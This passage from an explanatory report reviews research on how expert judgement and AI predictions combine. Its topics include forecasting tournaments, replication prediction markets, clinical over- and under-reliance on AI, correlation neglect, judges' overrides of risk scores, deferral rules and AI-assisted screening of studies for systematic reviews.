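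Part of the 0.96 probably comes from the yes-or-no format. If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 70%, both are too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't, so their errors are correlated even if they reasoned quite differently. The survey experiments are a better guide for a funder, which needs to know how large an effect will be. In those experiments, combining the model's forecasts with people's gave a squared error only about 3% lower than people's forecasts alone, once people's forecasts had been adjusted for systematic over- or underestimation.

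Prompting the models to reason differently was unreliable. Byun and Wilder told them to correct for likely human errors, to take a contrarian view or to rely on different information. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and dataset produced a negative correlation. When the models were told to be contrarian on the survey experiments, the correlation fell to −0.34 and the combined squared error was about 6% lower than for people alone, even though the model's own forecasts became less accurate.

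### A tournament with nothing private

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether experts could improve on a much stronger AI. They asked people and AI models to predict which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. They collected all the predictions within a 72-hour window in late 2025, while fundraising was still open and the results were unknown.

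The language models, managers and investors all used the same 500-word summaries, which left out the projects' names, the money raised so far and comments from backers. Each of 19 language models compared each of the 30 projects with every other twice, for a total of 870 comparisons per model, and the researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. A group of 346 managers together made the same comparisons. Three investors with MBA training and experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting ranked all the projects on paper, on camera and without any technology.

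The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average result of guessing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45 and the worst 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. An equal mix of the best investor and the best model scored 0.67, better than the investor but worse than the model alone.

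Replacing the equal weights with better ones would hardly have helped. The three scores imply a correlation of about 0.58 between the best investor's ranking and the model's. At that correlation, the best weight on the investor is only about 5%, and it improves the score by almost nothing, because the investor's ranking contained little useful information that the model's lacked. This estimate is rough because there were only 30 projects, and luck probably inflated both scores because the researchers identified the best investor and the best model from the results.

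Although the managers scored low, the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. That could matter to a funder that makes only a few grants. But two projects raised 78% of the top five's money, so the managers' result depends mostly on having picked those two.

Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to a much better AI makes decisions worse, but they note that this result may not hold where experts have richer information. Some scholars of business strategy argue that good judgement depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The investors in the tournament had little chance to use such knowledge because they could not meet the founders, handle a prototype or ring a supplier. Csaszar and colleagues expect that if everyone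 can buy the same forecasts, organisations with data that others lack will have the advantage.

### A market for predicting replications

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which people had much more information than the AI. The task was to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study with new data. A funder faces the same question when deciding which study to trust.

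The researchers used prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding does or does not replicate. Buying a "will replicate" contract pushes up its price, and they treated the final price as the probability that the finding would replicate. If the final price is $0.75 and the finding replicates, the error is 0.25.

The AI traders were simple agents, not language models, trained on 402 past replications using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistical results, its authors and the journal that published it. The human traders were 97 researchers, from PhD students to faculty, who received the full papers two days in advance. Each human trader had $25 to spend per market, and each agent had $500.

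Each market ran for 12 hours in April 2023, and together they covered 30 findings, five from each of six fields. In economics, sociology and psychology, the researchers ran markets with agents only, with people only and with both. The published prices give these results for the 15 findings in those three fields.

| Market | Right side of 50% | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
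| Agents only | 8 of 15 | 0.484 | 0.262 |
| People and agents | 7 of 15 | 0.453 | 0.258 |
| People only | 9 of 15 | 0.443 | 0.244 |
| Always 50% | – | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The table does not support Chakravorti and colleagues' conclusion that hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" those with only agents or only people. The hybrid market's average error was slightly lower than that of agents alone but slightly higher than that of people alone. On squared error, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it did no better than forecasting 50% every time. With 15 findings, none of these differences is reliable.

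The people-only market may even have done better than the table shows. The paper lists the market's final price for one sociology finding that replicated as 0.23, but also lists the market as predicting that the finding would replicate, so one of the two entries must be wrong.

Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in their public review of the paper, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, that the agents predicted all 30 findings would replicate, at prices between about 0.62 and 0.76, but only 17 did. The agents could barely tell one finding from another, so doing better than them is weak evidence that people and AI work well together. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three other AI systems of the time, with methods including synthetic prediction markets, that also failed to distinguish findings that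 replicated from those that did not.

### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Adding people to the AI made predictions worse in the venture tournament and perhaps slightly better in the replication markets. The difference in AI quality is enough to explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of the best investor, while the trading agents had so little information that almost any informed person could have improved on them. In both tests the combination performed better than one of its parts and worse than the other, as an average often does. The hybrid market looks like a success only when compared with the agents, and the mix of investor and model would also look like a success if compared with the investor.

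The investors read the same summaries as the models. In the markets, the researchers could read whole papers and draw on their knowledge of the field, while the agents had 41 features. A current language model could also read whole papers, which would remove much of the researchers' advantage.

How the judgements were combined may also have mattered. Csaszar and colleagues gave the investor equal weight on every project. Traders can stay out of a market they know nothing about and buy when they think the price is wrong, which should give their judgement more influence where they know more. Most of the researchers reported trading on their own beliefs about the findings, but some followed price movements, which the agents had helped to cause, and others had no clear strategy.

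Neither test covers the case that matters most to a funder, in which a strong AI has read everything published and an expert has just come back from the district. The averaging formula suggests such an expert could help a lot, but only if the local facts make a large difference and the AI does not already have them.

### Training models to find what others miss

Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may need to train models specifically to complement people, since instructions alone rarely work. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach, training a small language model to search a text for information that an existing recommendation, from a person or another AI, has missed.

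In one of their examples, an AI estimates the risk of heart trouble from a chest X-ray, and a radiologist has written a report on the same image. A language model first lists findings that appear in the reports, such as an enlarged heart. A statistical model then estimates how much each finding improves decisions for someone who already has the AI's risk score. Even a strong sign of heart trouble adds nothing if the score already reflects it. The researchers train the language model on the smallest set of findings that most improves each decision. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for useful findings and gives it nothing for ones not in the report.

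Guo and colleagues tested whether this helps people in an experiment with 232 online participants. Each participant saw a conversation with a chatbot and one demographic group's judgement of whether it was toxic, then predicted the majority view of a wider set of raters. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no other help, and 60.9% of the time when they also saw the trained model's list of missed signals. Seeing a direct prediction from a model trained for accuracy did not help, even though it contained more useful information: participants were right 48.2% of the time. A reader can check a specific signal against the conversation, which is harder to do with a prediction alone.

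In another experiment, the trained model searched human reviews of scientific papers for points that an AI-written review had missed. A second AI then predicted whether each paper had been accepted. Its accuracy was 76.6% with the paper and the human reviews, and 78.9% when it also had the list of missed points. The list gave the second AI no new facts, since every point came from reviews it already had, but helped it notice those points.

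Two doctors who looked at the heart cases found most of the signals sensible. In one case, however, the model missed the patient's history of heart problems, which one of the doctors considered relevant.

The method has more serious limits for a funder. It needs many past cases with known outcomes, and it drops findings that appear too rarely for the researchers to estimate their value. That may exclude facts like the broken leg in Meehl's example, which are unusual but should overturn a prediction. Months of unpaid wages in one district could easily be too rare to include, and if nobody has written about them, no model can find them in a text.

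## How experts use an AI's answer

An expert who knows things the AI doesn't can still do worse with its help than the AI would do alone. Suppose a funder's expert thinks a vitamin A programme will meet the funder's bar and the AI predicts that it won't. The expert has to work out which of them is right, and can make a mistake by following the AI when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or rejecting it when it is right (*under-reliance*).

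### Eight ways a case can turn out

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out how many of these mistakes an expert-AI pair can tolerate. They consider yes-or-no questions that an expert answers once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterwards. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. The table shows how many times each pattern occurred in two of the seven clinical studies they analysed. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips.

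| Expert at first | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

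*Human correction* holds if, in cases where the expert and the AI disagree and the final decision sides with the expert, the AI is wrong more often than right. In the knee study, the radiologists overruled the AI 440 times. The AI was wrong in 202 of those cases and right in 238, so human correction did not hold.

*Algorithmic correction* holds if, among the cases where the final decision sides with the AI against the expert, the expert is wrong more often than right. The radiologists deferred to the AI in 67 cases. They had been wrong in 46 of those and right in 21, so algorithmic correction held.

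Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision always keeps an answer on which the expert and the AI agree, the pair achieves synergy exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. When agreed answers are kept, the final decision differs from the AI's answer only if the expert overrules it. Overruling a wrong answer gives the pair one more right answer than the AI alone, and overruling a right answer gives it one fewer. The pair therefore beats the AI only if the expert overrules more wrong answers than right ones, which is human correction. Similarly, the pair beats the expert only if giving way to the AI gains more right answers than it loses, which is algorithmic correction.

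Experts sometimes abandon an answer on which they and the AI agree. Synergy then requires the net gain from each kind of correction to exceed the net loss from abandoning these shared answers. In the knee study, overruling the AI gained 202 right answers and lost 238, for a net loss of 36. The radiologists also abandoned 11 shared answers that were right and one that was wrong, for a net loss of another 10. They ended up with 1,196 right answers out of 1,548 (0.77). This was 46 fewer than the AI alone (0.80) and 15 more than they had at first (0.76).

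In the colorectal study, endoscopists gained overall both from overruling the AI and from deferring to it. When they overruled it, they corrected 954 of its wrong answers and rejected 251 right ones. When they deferred to it, they corrected 827 of their own wrong answers and gave up 540 right ones. They also gained slightly from changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed. Their final decisions were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the AI.

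The theorem is close to bookkeeping. Its two conditions show where a pair loses accuracy, but not why the expert chose badly.

### Holding on to wrong answers

The same counts show how well each group could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In their 507 disagreements with the AI, the radiologists kept 91% of their right answers but also 84% of their wrong ones. The endoscopists kept 64% of their right answers and only 23% of their wrong ones.

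The endoscopists over-relied on their AI more than the radiologists did. When the AI disagreed with them, the endoscopists gave up 36% of their right answers, compared with 9% for the radiologists. The endoscopists still gained more from the AI because they also gave up most of their wrong answers. A funder that measures only how often its experts follow a wrong AI could conclude that the radiologists used theirs better.

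The table below gives the results of all seven studies. The last two columns count the disagreements in which the expert overruled the AI and those in which the expert gave way to it.

| Study | Expert | AI | Final | Overruled AI: rightly / wrongly | Gave way: rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
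| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Only the last three studies showed synergy. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, but human correction failed in the first four, the only ones in which the AI was more accurate than the experts. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which an AI with a clear advantage can prevent synergy if experts fail to spot its errors.

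Overruling a more accurate AI tends to backfire partly because the AI is right in most disagreements. In the bleeding study it was right in 68% of them, so experts who overruled it at random would have been right 32% of the time. The experts were actually right 39% of the time. They had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, but they needed to be right more than half the time for overruling it to improve accuracy.

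In Campagner and colleagues' counts, experts in the four studies without synergy kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and most of the damage came from overruling the AI when it was right. This is evidence against their suggestion that a strong AI makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting it. Experts can also rely on an AI too little and still achieve synergy. In the ulcerative colitis study, they rejected the AI's right answer 345 times and accepted it only 174 times, but they correctly overruled its wrong answers often enough to make up for this.

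Seven studies are too few to settle what causes the trap. Five of them, including all four failures, used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. The two with a real AI both showed synergy, but their experts were also slightly better than the AI, so either difference could explain the result. The spinal study, which found the largest gain, used only 12 X-ray images.

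### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Yes-or-no answers show when experts choose badly but little about how they reason. In a radiology experiment first reported in a 2023 working paper, researchers examined that reasoning more closely by asking for probabilities. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest analysis.

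In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and test results, which the AI was not given. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

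Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but showing them its predictions did not combine that information with the AI's greater accuracy.

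Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worsened them when it was unsure. More evidence never makes someone do worse on average if they combine it correctly, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in using the predictions.

To identify these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Such a reasoner starts with the odds suggested by their own evidence and multiplies them by a factor representing how strongly the AI's prediction points towards the abnormality. The model allows radiologists to give either part too much or too little weight:

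final odds = (own odds)^d × (AI factor)^b

In the model that best fitted the radiologists, the weight on their own evidence (d) was 0.88 and the weight on the AI's evidence (b) was 0.26. An ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is new evidence that should multiply those odds by 4. The radiologist should then move to even odds, a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves only to about 30%.

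The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as separate from their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. If the AI's prediction rests entirely on a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, the correct factor is 1 and the probability should stay at 20%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap again moves to about 30%, which is now too far.

Ignoring the overlap can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients and the AI predicts a 30% chance that this patient has it. Alone, that prediction is evidence that the abnormality is present. But if the X-ray looks so suspicious that the radiologist expected the AI to predict 60%, a prediction of 30% is evidence that the abnormality is absent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that about 22% of assessments were at risk of this kind of error, and on average those assessments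 got worse when radiologists saw the AI's prediction. Giving the AI too little weight could not alone have caused this harm, because it only makes people move too little in the right direction.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's predictions. They add that the AI and radiologists may be substitutes on a particular case but complements in the job as a whole, which includes many other tasks.

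The results varied between radiologists, and 48% did improve with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to generative AI.

In a later experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people checked facts online with the help of an AI's predictions. They again gave the AI too little weight, apparently more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they doubted the AI's. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the others added almost nothing.

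### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* is treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its effects. In the model, the expert and the AI each average a set of equally reliable clues, and some clues are in both sets.

Suppose the clues are studies of a health programme. The expert has read 10 studies and the AI has read 5, 4 of which the expert has also read. Together they have read 11 different studies, which should all count equally. An expert who neglects the overlap combines their own average with the AI's as if the two came from 15 different studies, so the 4 shared studies count twice.

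If an estimate from one study has an average squared error of 100, an estimate from n different studies has an average squared error of 100/n. The table compares an expert who double-counts evidence with one who makes the best use of the same evidence.

| Studies the AI has read | Of which the expert has read | Expert alone | AI alone | Expert who double-counts | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
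| 5 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the AI makes the expert slightly worse, because the harm from counting four studies twice outweighs the benefit of adding one the expert hasn't read. In the second row, the AI adds three new studies and repeats only two, so it helps despite the double-counting.

In the third row, the AI has read far more than the expert. The expert has two studies that the AI lacks, and using them properly would improve the AI's estimate. But the expert also counts eight studies twice, which adds more error than the two extra studies remove, so the funder would do better using the AI alone.

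To put this in general terms, let H be the number of studies the expert has read, A the number the AI has read and λ the share of the AI's studies that the expert already knows. Leaving out any knowledge the expert had before reading the studies, which the full model includes, the double-counting expert's error is:

100 × [1/(H + A) + 2λA/(H + A)²]

The first term is the error if nothing overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below one half, the AI always helps this expert. If λ is above one half, the AI helps only when A is greater than H(2λ − 1). At 80% overlap, an expert who has read 10 studies is helped only by an AI that has read more than 6. An AI that had read 10, including 8 of the expert's, would reduce the error from 10 to 9.

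When experts double-count information that they and an AI share, a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know can make their judgements worse, though a better AI with the same overlap can improve them. Amin and colleagues show that if AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting, the AI alone eventually does best. In their model, an ideal reasoner with the expert's information would always do better than the AI alone, because the expert's extra clues always have some value.

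In the model, the expert understands how reliable the AI is and gives its evidence full weight. The radiologists gave it about a quarter of that weight, which should limit the harm from counting the same evidence twice but also means they made less use of the AI's new evidence. Telling a funder's expert to trust the AI more could therefore make their judgement worse unless they also learn which parts of its answer repeat evidence they have already used.

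### Physicians who believed a false label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether experts correct these habits once they see how often the AI is wrong, in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

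In the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, the labels were meaningless. With either label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

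In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero.

The physicians' choices may have helped hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and saw about 19 recover, then treated about 17 of the others and saw about 12 recover. The recovery rate among treated patients was 70% in both groups, but the first group gave the physician more successes to remember. A funder could make the same mistake with a tool that labels programmes as promising. If the funder mostly funds programmes with that label, it will see more successes among them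 than among the others, even if the label doesn't predict success.

The effect did not depend on how physicians felt about AI. It may not be specific to AI either, because an earlier experiment by the same group found the same pattern among members of the public when the labels were not attributed to an AI. The task was much simpler than medical practice. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested.

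That lack of other information may explain why these physicians followed the AI so readily, whereas the radiologists, who had an X-ray to interpret and their own opinion to defend, gave it too little weight. A funder may therefore find that experts rely too little on AI when they have studied a programme closely, and too much when they are screening a long list of programmes they know little about.

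### Judges who override risk scores

Courts provide evidence from real decisions. Many American judges see a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and find that judges often override the scores and show little sign of relying on them too much. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing decreased over time.

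In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of mistaken leniency and mistaken harshness did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no score.

An expert who often overrules a tool like this may be using it well. An analysis of the same trial found that the score's recommendations were less accurate than the judges' own decisions and unnecessarily harsh. Other scores used before trial are also only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and one who does not, they rank the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

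Whether an override helps depends on what information the judge uses beyond the algorithm's score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Angelova and colleagues' study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will reoffend or miss court.

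Overrides can also reflect bias. In Virginia, judges tended to depart from the recommendation by giving Black defendants longer sentences. Some overrides reflect a judge's view that a low-risk offender still deserves punishment, rather than a different prediction of risk. Mistaken overrides are also hard to identify, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Similarly, a funder cannot observe how the programmes it rejects would have performed.

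### Which remedies work

One common remedy for over-reliance is to have experts commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred to it more. Judging first can therefore reduce over-reliance, but experts judged first in all seven of the clinical studies above, and four of the seven expert-AI pairs still did worse than the AI alone, mainly because experts stuck to wrong answers. The remedy suits a funder whose experts accept whatever answer the AI gives, but it could make things worse for one whose experts already ignore the AI.

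Explanations do not reliably help experts judge an AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with a deliberately biased AI. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw only its predictions and 63.9% when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the research that Columbia describes, physicians deferred to a language model especially strongly when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. An explanation can help an expert find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

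General training in AI does not stop experts from anchoring on its answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which some physicians received advice containing errors and others received error-free advice. According to the health newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and for half of them the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. The physicians still tended to anchor on the AI's answers. All of them had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

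Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, but this made no significant difference to the results either. This makes sense if the radiologists were already trying to be accurate but did not know how to combine the two sources of evidence.

Changing what the AI provides looks more promising. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment, suggests in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI to focus on information people are not already using. The AI's evidence would then overlap less with the experts' own, so experts would make a smaller error by treating the two as independent. Guo and colleagues had some success with a version of this idea, as described earlier.

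A funder can also use a formula to combine the expert's answer with the AI's, rather than leaving that to the expert. In the radiology experiment, a statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with the probabilities radiologists gave without seeing those predictions was more accurate than the AI alone. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, the AI gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time, and the formula did so 88% of the time. The radiologists' judgements therefore contained information that could improve on the AI, even though seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues warn that experts who know a formula will adjust their answers may start to change what they report.

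## Dividing the work between AI and experts

If experts are bad at combining an AI's answers with their own, a funder can instead use *deferral*, a rule that assigns each case to either the AI or the expert to decide alone. Campagner and colleagues distinguish this from merging two judgements, which their theorem covers. Under deferral, the expert never sees the AI's answer, so cannot wrongly follow or reject it. The difficulty is choosing which cases to give to the AI.

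### Which cases the expert should decide

For a single case, let eA be the chance that the AI is wrong, eH the chance that the expert is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of the expert's time. If the AI decides, the average cost is L × eA. If the expert decides, it is L × eH + c. The expert should therefore decide when:

L × (eA − eH) > c

In *Who Should Predict*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) train AI systems on a version of this trade-off. Their formula adds up the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases the AI passes on, with an optional penalty for using the expert.

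Suppose a funder's proposals come in two kinds, with these invented error rates.

| Proposals | Share | AI wrong | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 5% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 7.6% | 7.0% |

The AI's total is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, and the expert's is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7.0%. If the AI decides the easy proposals and the expert decides the hard ones, the total falls to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%.

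If the expert charges $100 per proposal, having them decide only the 20 hard proposals in every 100 costs $2,000 and avoids 3 of the AI's 7.6 errors, or $667 per error avoided. Having the expert decide all 100 would cost $10,000 and avoid only 0.6 errors, or almost $17,000 per error avoided, because the expert makes more errors than the AI on easy proposals. Paying the expert to decide the hard proposals is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $667.

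When experts have time for only some of the cases, the funder should send them the ones where L × (eA − eH), the cost of a mistake times the expert's advantage in error rate over the AI, is largest, which may not be the hardest ones. An expert advantage of 5 percentage points is worth $50,000 if a mistake would cost $1 million, while an advantage of 15 points is worth $3,000 if a mistake would cost $20,000.

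### When the AI cannot tell which cases are hard

The example assumes that somebody can sort the proposals correctly before anyone has assessed them. Suppose the AI still passes 20 of every 100 proposals to experts, but some of those are easy and it keeps some of the hard ones.

| Hard proposals among the 20 passed on | Errors per 100 proposals |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 6.4 |
| 4 (a random choice) | 7.5 |
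| 0 | 8.2 |

Splitting the work beats using the expert alone only if at least 7 of the 20 proposals are hard. If the AI sends the expert only easy proposals, the funder pays for the expert's time and gets worse decisions than the AI would have made alone. This could happen if the AI is most confident where the published evidence is most misleading.

Combining an AI's judgement with an expert's does not always improve accuracy, even if both are *calibrated*, meaning that when they give programmes an 80% chance of success, 80% of those programmes succeed. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them, following whoever is more confident, or asking the expert only when the AI is unsure. They prove that unless the rule essentially always follows the same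 party, it will be less accurate than both of them in some situations.

Here is one such situation, again with invented figures for 100 proposals.

| Proposals | AI's probability of success | Expert's probability of success | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | All succeed |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | All fail |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | All fail |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | All succeed |

The AI and the expert are both calibrated. Each gives 75 programmes an 80% chance of success, of which 60 succeed, and 25 a 40% chance, of which 10 succeed. Predicting success whenever the probability is above 50%, each gets 75 of the 100 right. A funder that follows whoever is more confident gets only 60 right, because it predicts success in all 30 disagreements and all of those programmes fail. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

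The AI's 80% is accurate across all its forecasts but far too high when the expert disagrees. A funder that had studied past cases would know this and could get all 100 right from the same forecasts. Peng and colleagues therefore conclude that a funder needs data on how the AI's predictions, the expert's predictions and the outcomes are related. It would also help if the AI's and the expert's errors were independent, but nobody can guarantee that.

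The theorem shows only that no averaging or deferral rule is safe in every situation, not that such rules usually fail. The one exception is that following a calibrated party is always right when it is completely certain. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's broken leg example. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure may be wrong for the cases in which the other party disagrees.

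### Learning when to defer

The simplest way to learn a deferral rule is to train an AI to be as accurate as possible, estimate where the expert goes wrong, and send the expert every case that the AI is more likely than the expert to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues instead train the AI and the deferral rule together, because the simpler method does not let the AI adapt to the expert. If the expert is excellent on rural programmes, for example, the AI could give up some accuracy there to improve on urban ones.

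This is hard even in a simple setting. Suppose the AI and the sorting rule each add up weighted facts about a case and compare the total with a threshold, and that some choice of weights would give no errors. A computer can easily find such weights for the AI alone, but Mozannar and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always find weights for both together that do even slightly better than a coin toss, unless NP and RP, two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that finding the best fixed rule is also computationally hard when experts have time for only a limited number of cases, and uses this to justify rules that involve some randomness.

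These are also worst-case results, and they matter less to a funder than they might seem. Mozannar and colleagues give a method that finds the best answer for moderately sized problems, and a faster approximate one that did well in their tests. A funder's problems are small enough for a computer to solve, but the funder may have too few past cases to learn from. Learning to defer requires cases for which the funder has both the expert's answer and the truth. In the first example, 100 past proposals would include 20 hard ones, on which the AI would be wrong about 6 times and the expert about 3. That gap could easily arise by chance even if the AI and the expert were equally good.

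### Screening studies for a systematic review

Systematic reviews are better suited to dividing the work, because they involve thousands of similar small decisions. Most of these come in screening, when reviewers use titles and abstracts to choose which papers to read in full. The key measure is *sensitivity*, the share of eligible studies that the reviewers keep, because they can rule out a wrongly kept study in a few minutes at the next stage but may never notice one they wrongly excluded.

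The effect on sensitivity depends on where in the process the AI is used. Suppose a review has 4,000 abstracts, of which 100 are eligible, and a person takes a minute to screen each. One person finds 85 of the eligible studies, and the AI keeps 600 records, including 90 of the eligible studies. Suppose also that each screener, human or AI, misses studies independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Eligible studies kept | Hours spent screening |
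|---|---|---|
| Two people, keeping any study that either keeps | 98 | 133 |
| One person and the AI, keeping any study that either keeps | 98–99 | 67 |
| AI first, then two people on the 600 it keeps | 88 | 20 |
| AI alone | 90 | 0 |

As a second screener, the AI halves the hours without reducing sensitivity, because a person can catch what it misses. As a first screener, it saves far more time, but nobody sees the 10 studies it rejects, and the people then miss a couple more. The sensitivity figure for the second screener is optimistic, though, because the pair would keep only 90 studies if the person also missed everything the AI misses. Someone must also rule out the 510 ineligible records the AI lets through, which at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, most of the time saved.

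The AI may also be much better than the people it replaces. At the rates in the otto-SR test described earlier, two human reviewers would keep only about 82 of 100 eligible studies, and the AI would keep 15 more. That 82 is well below the 98 in the table, perhaps because both reviewers miss the same studies or wrongly exclude some when they settle disagreements.

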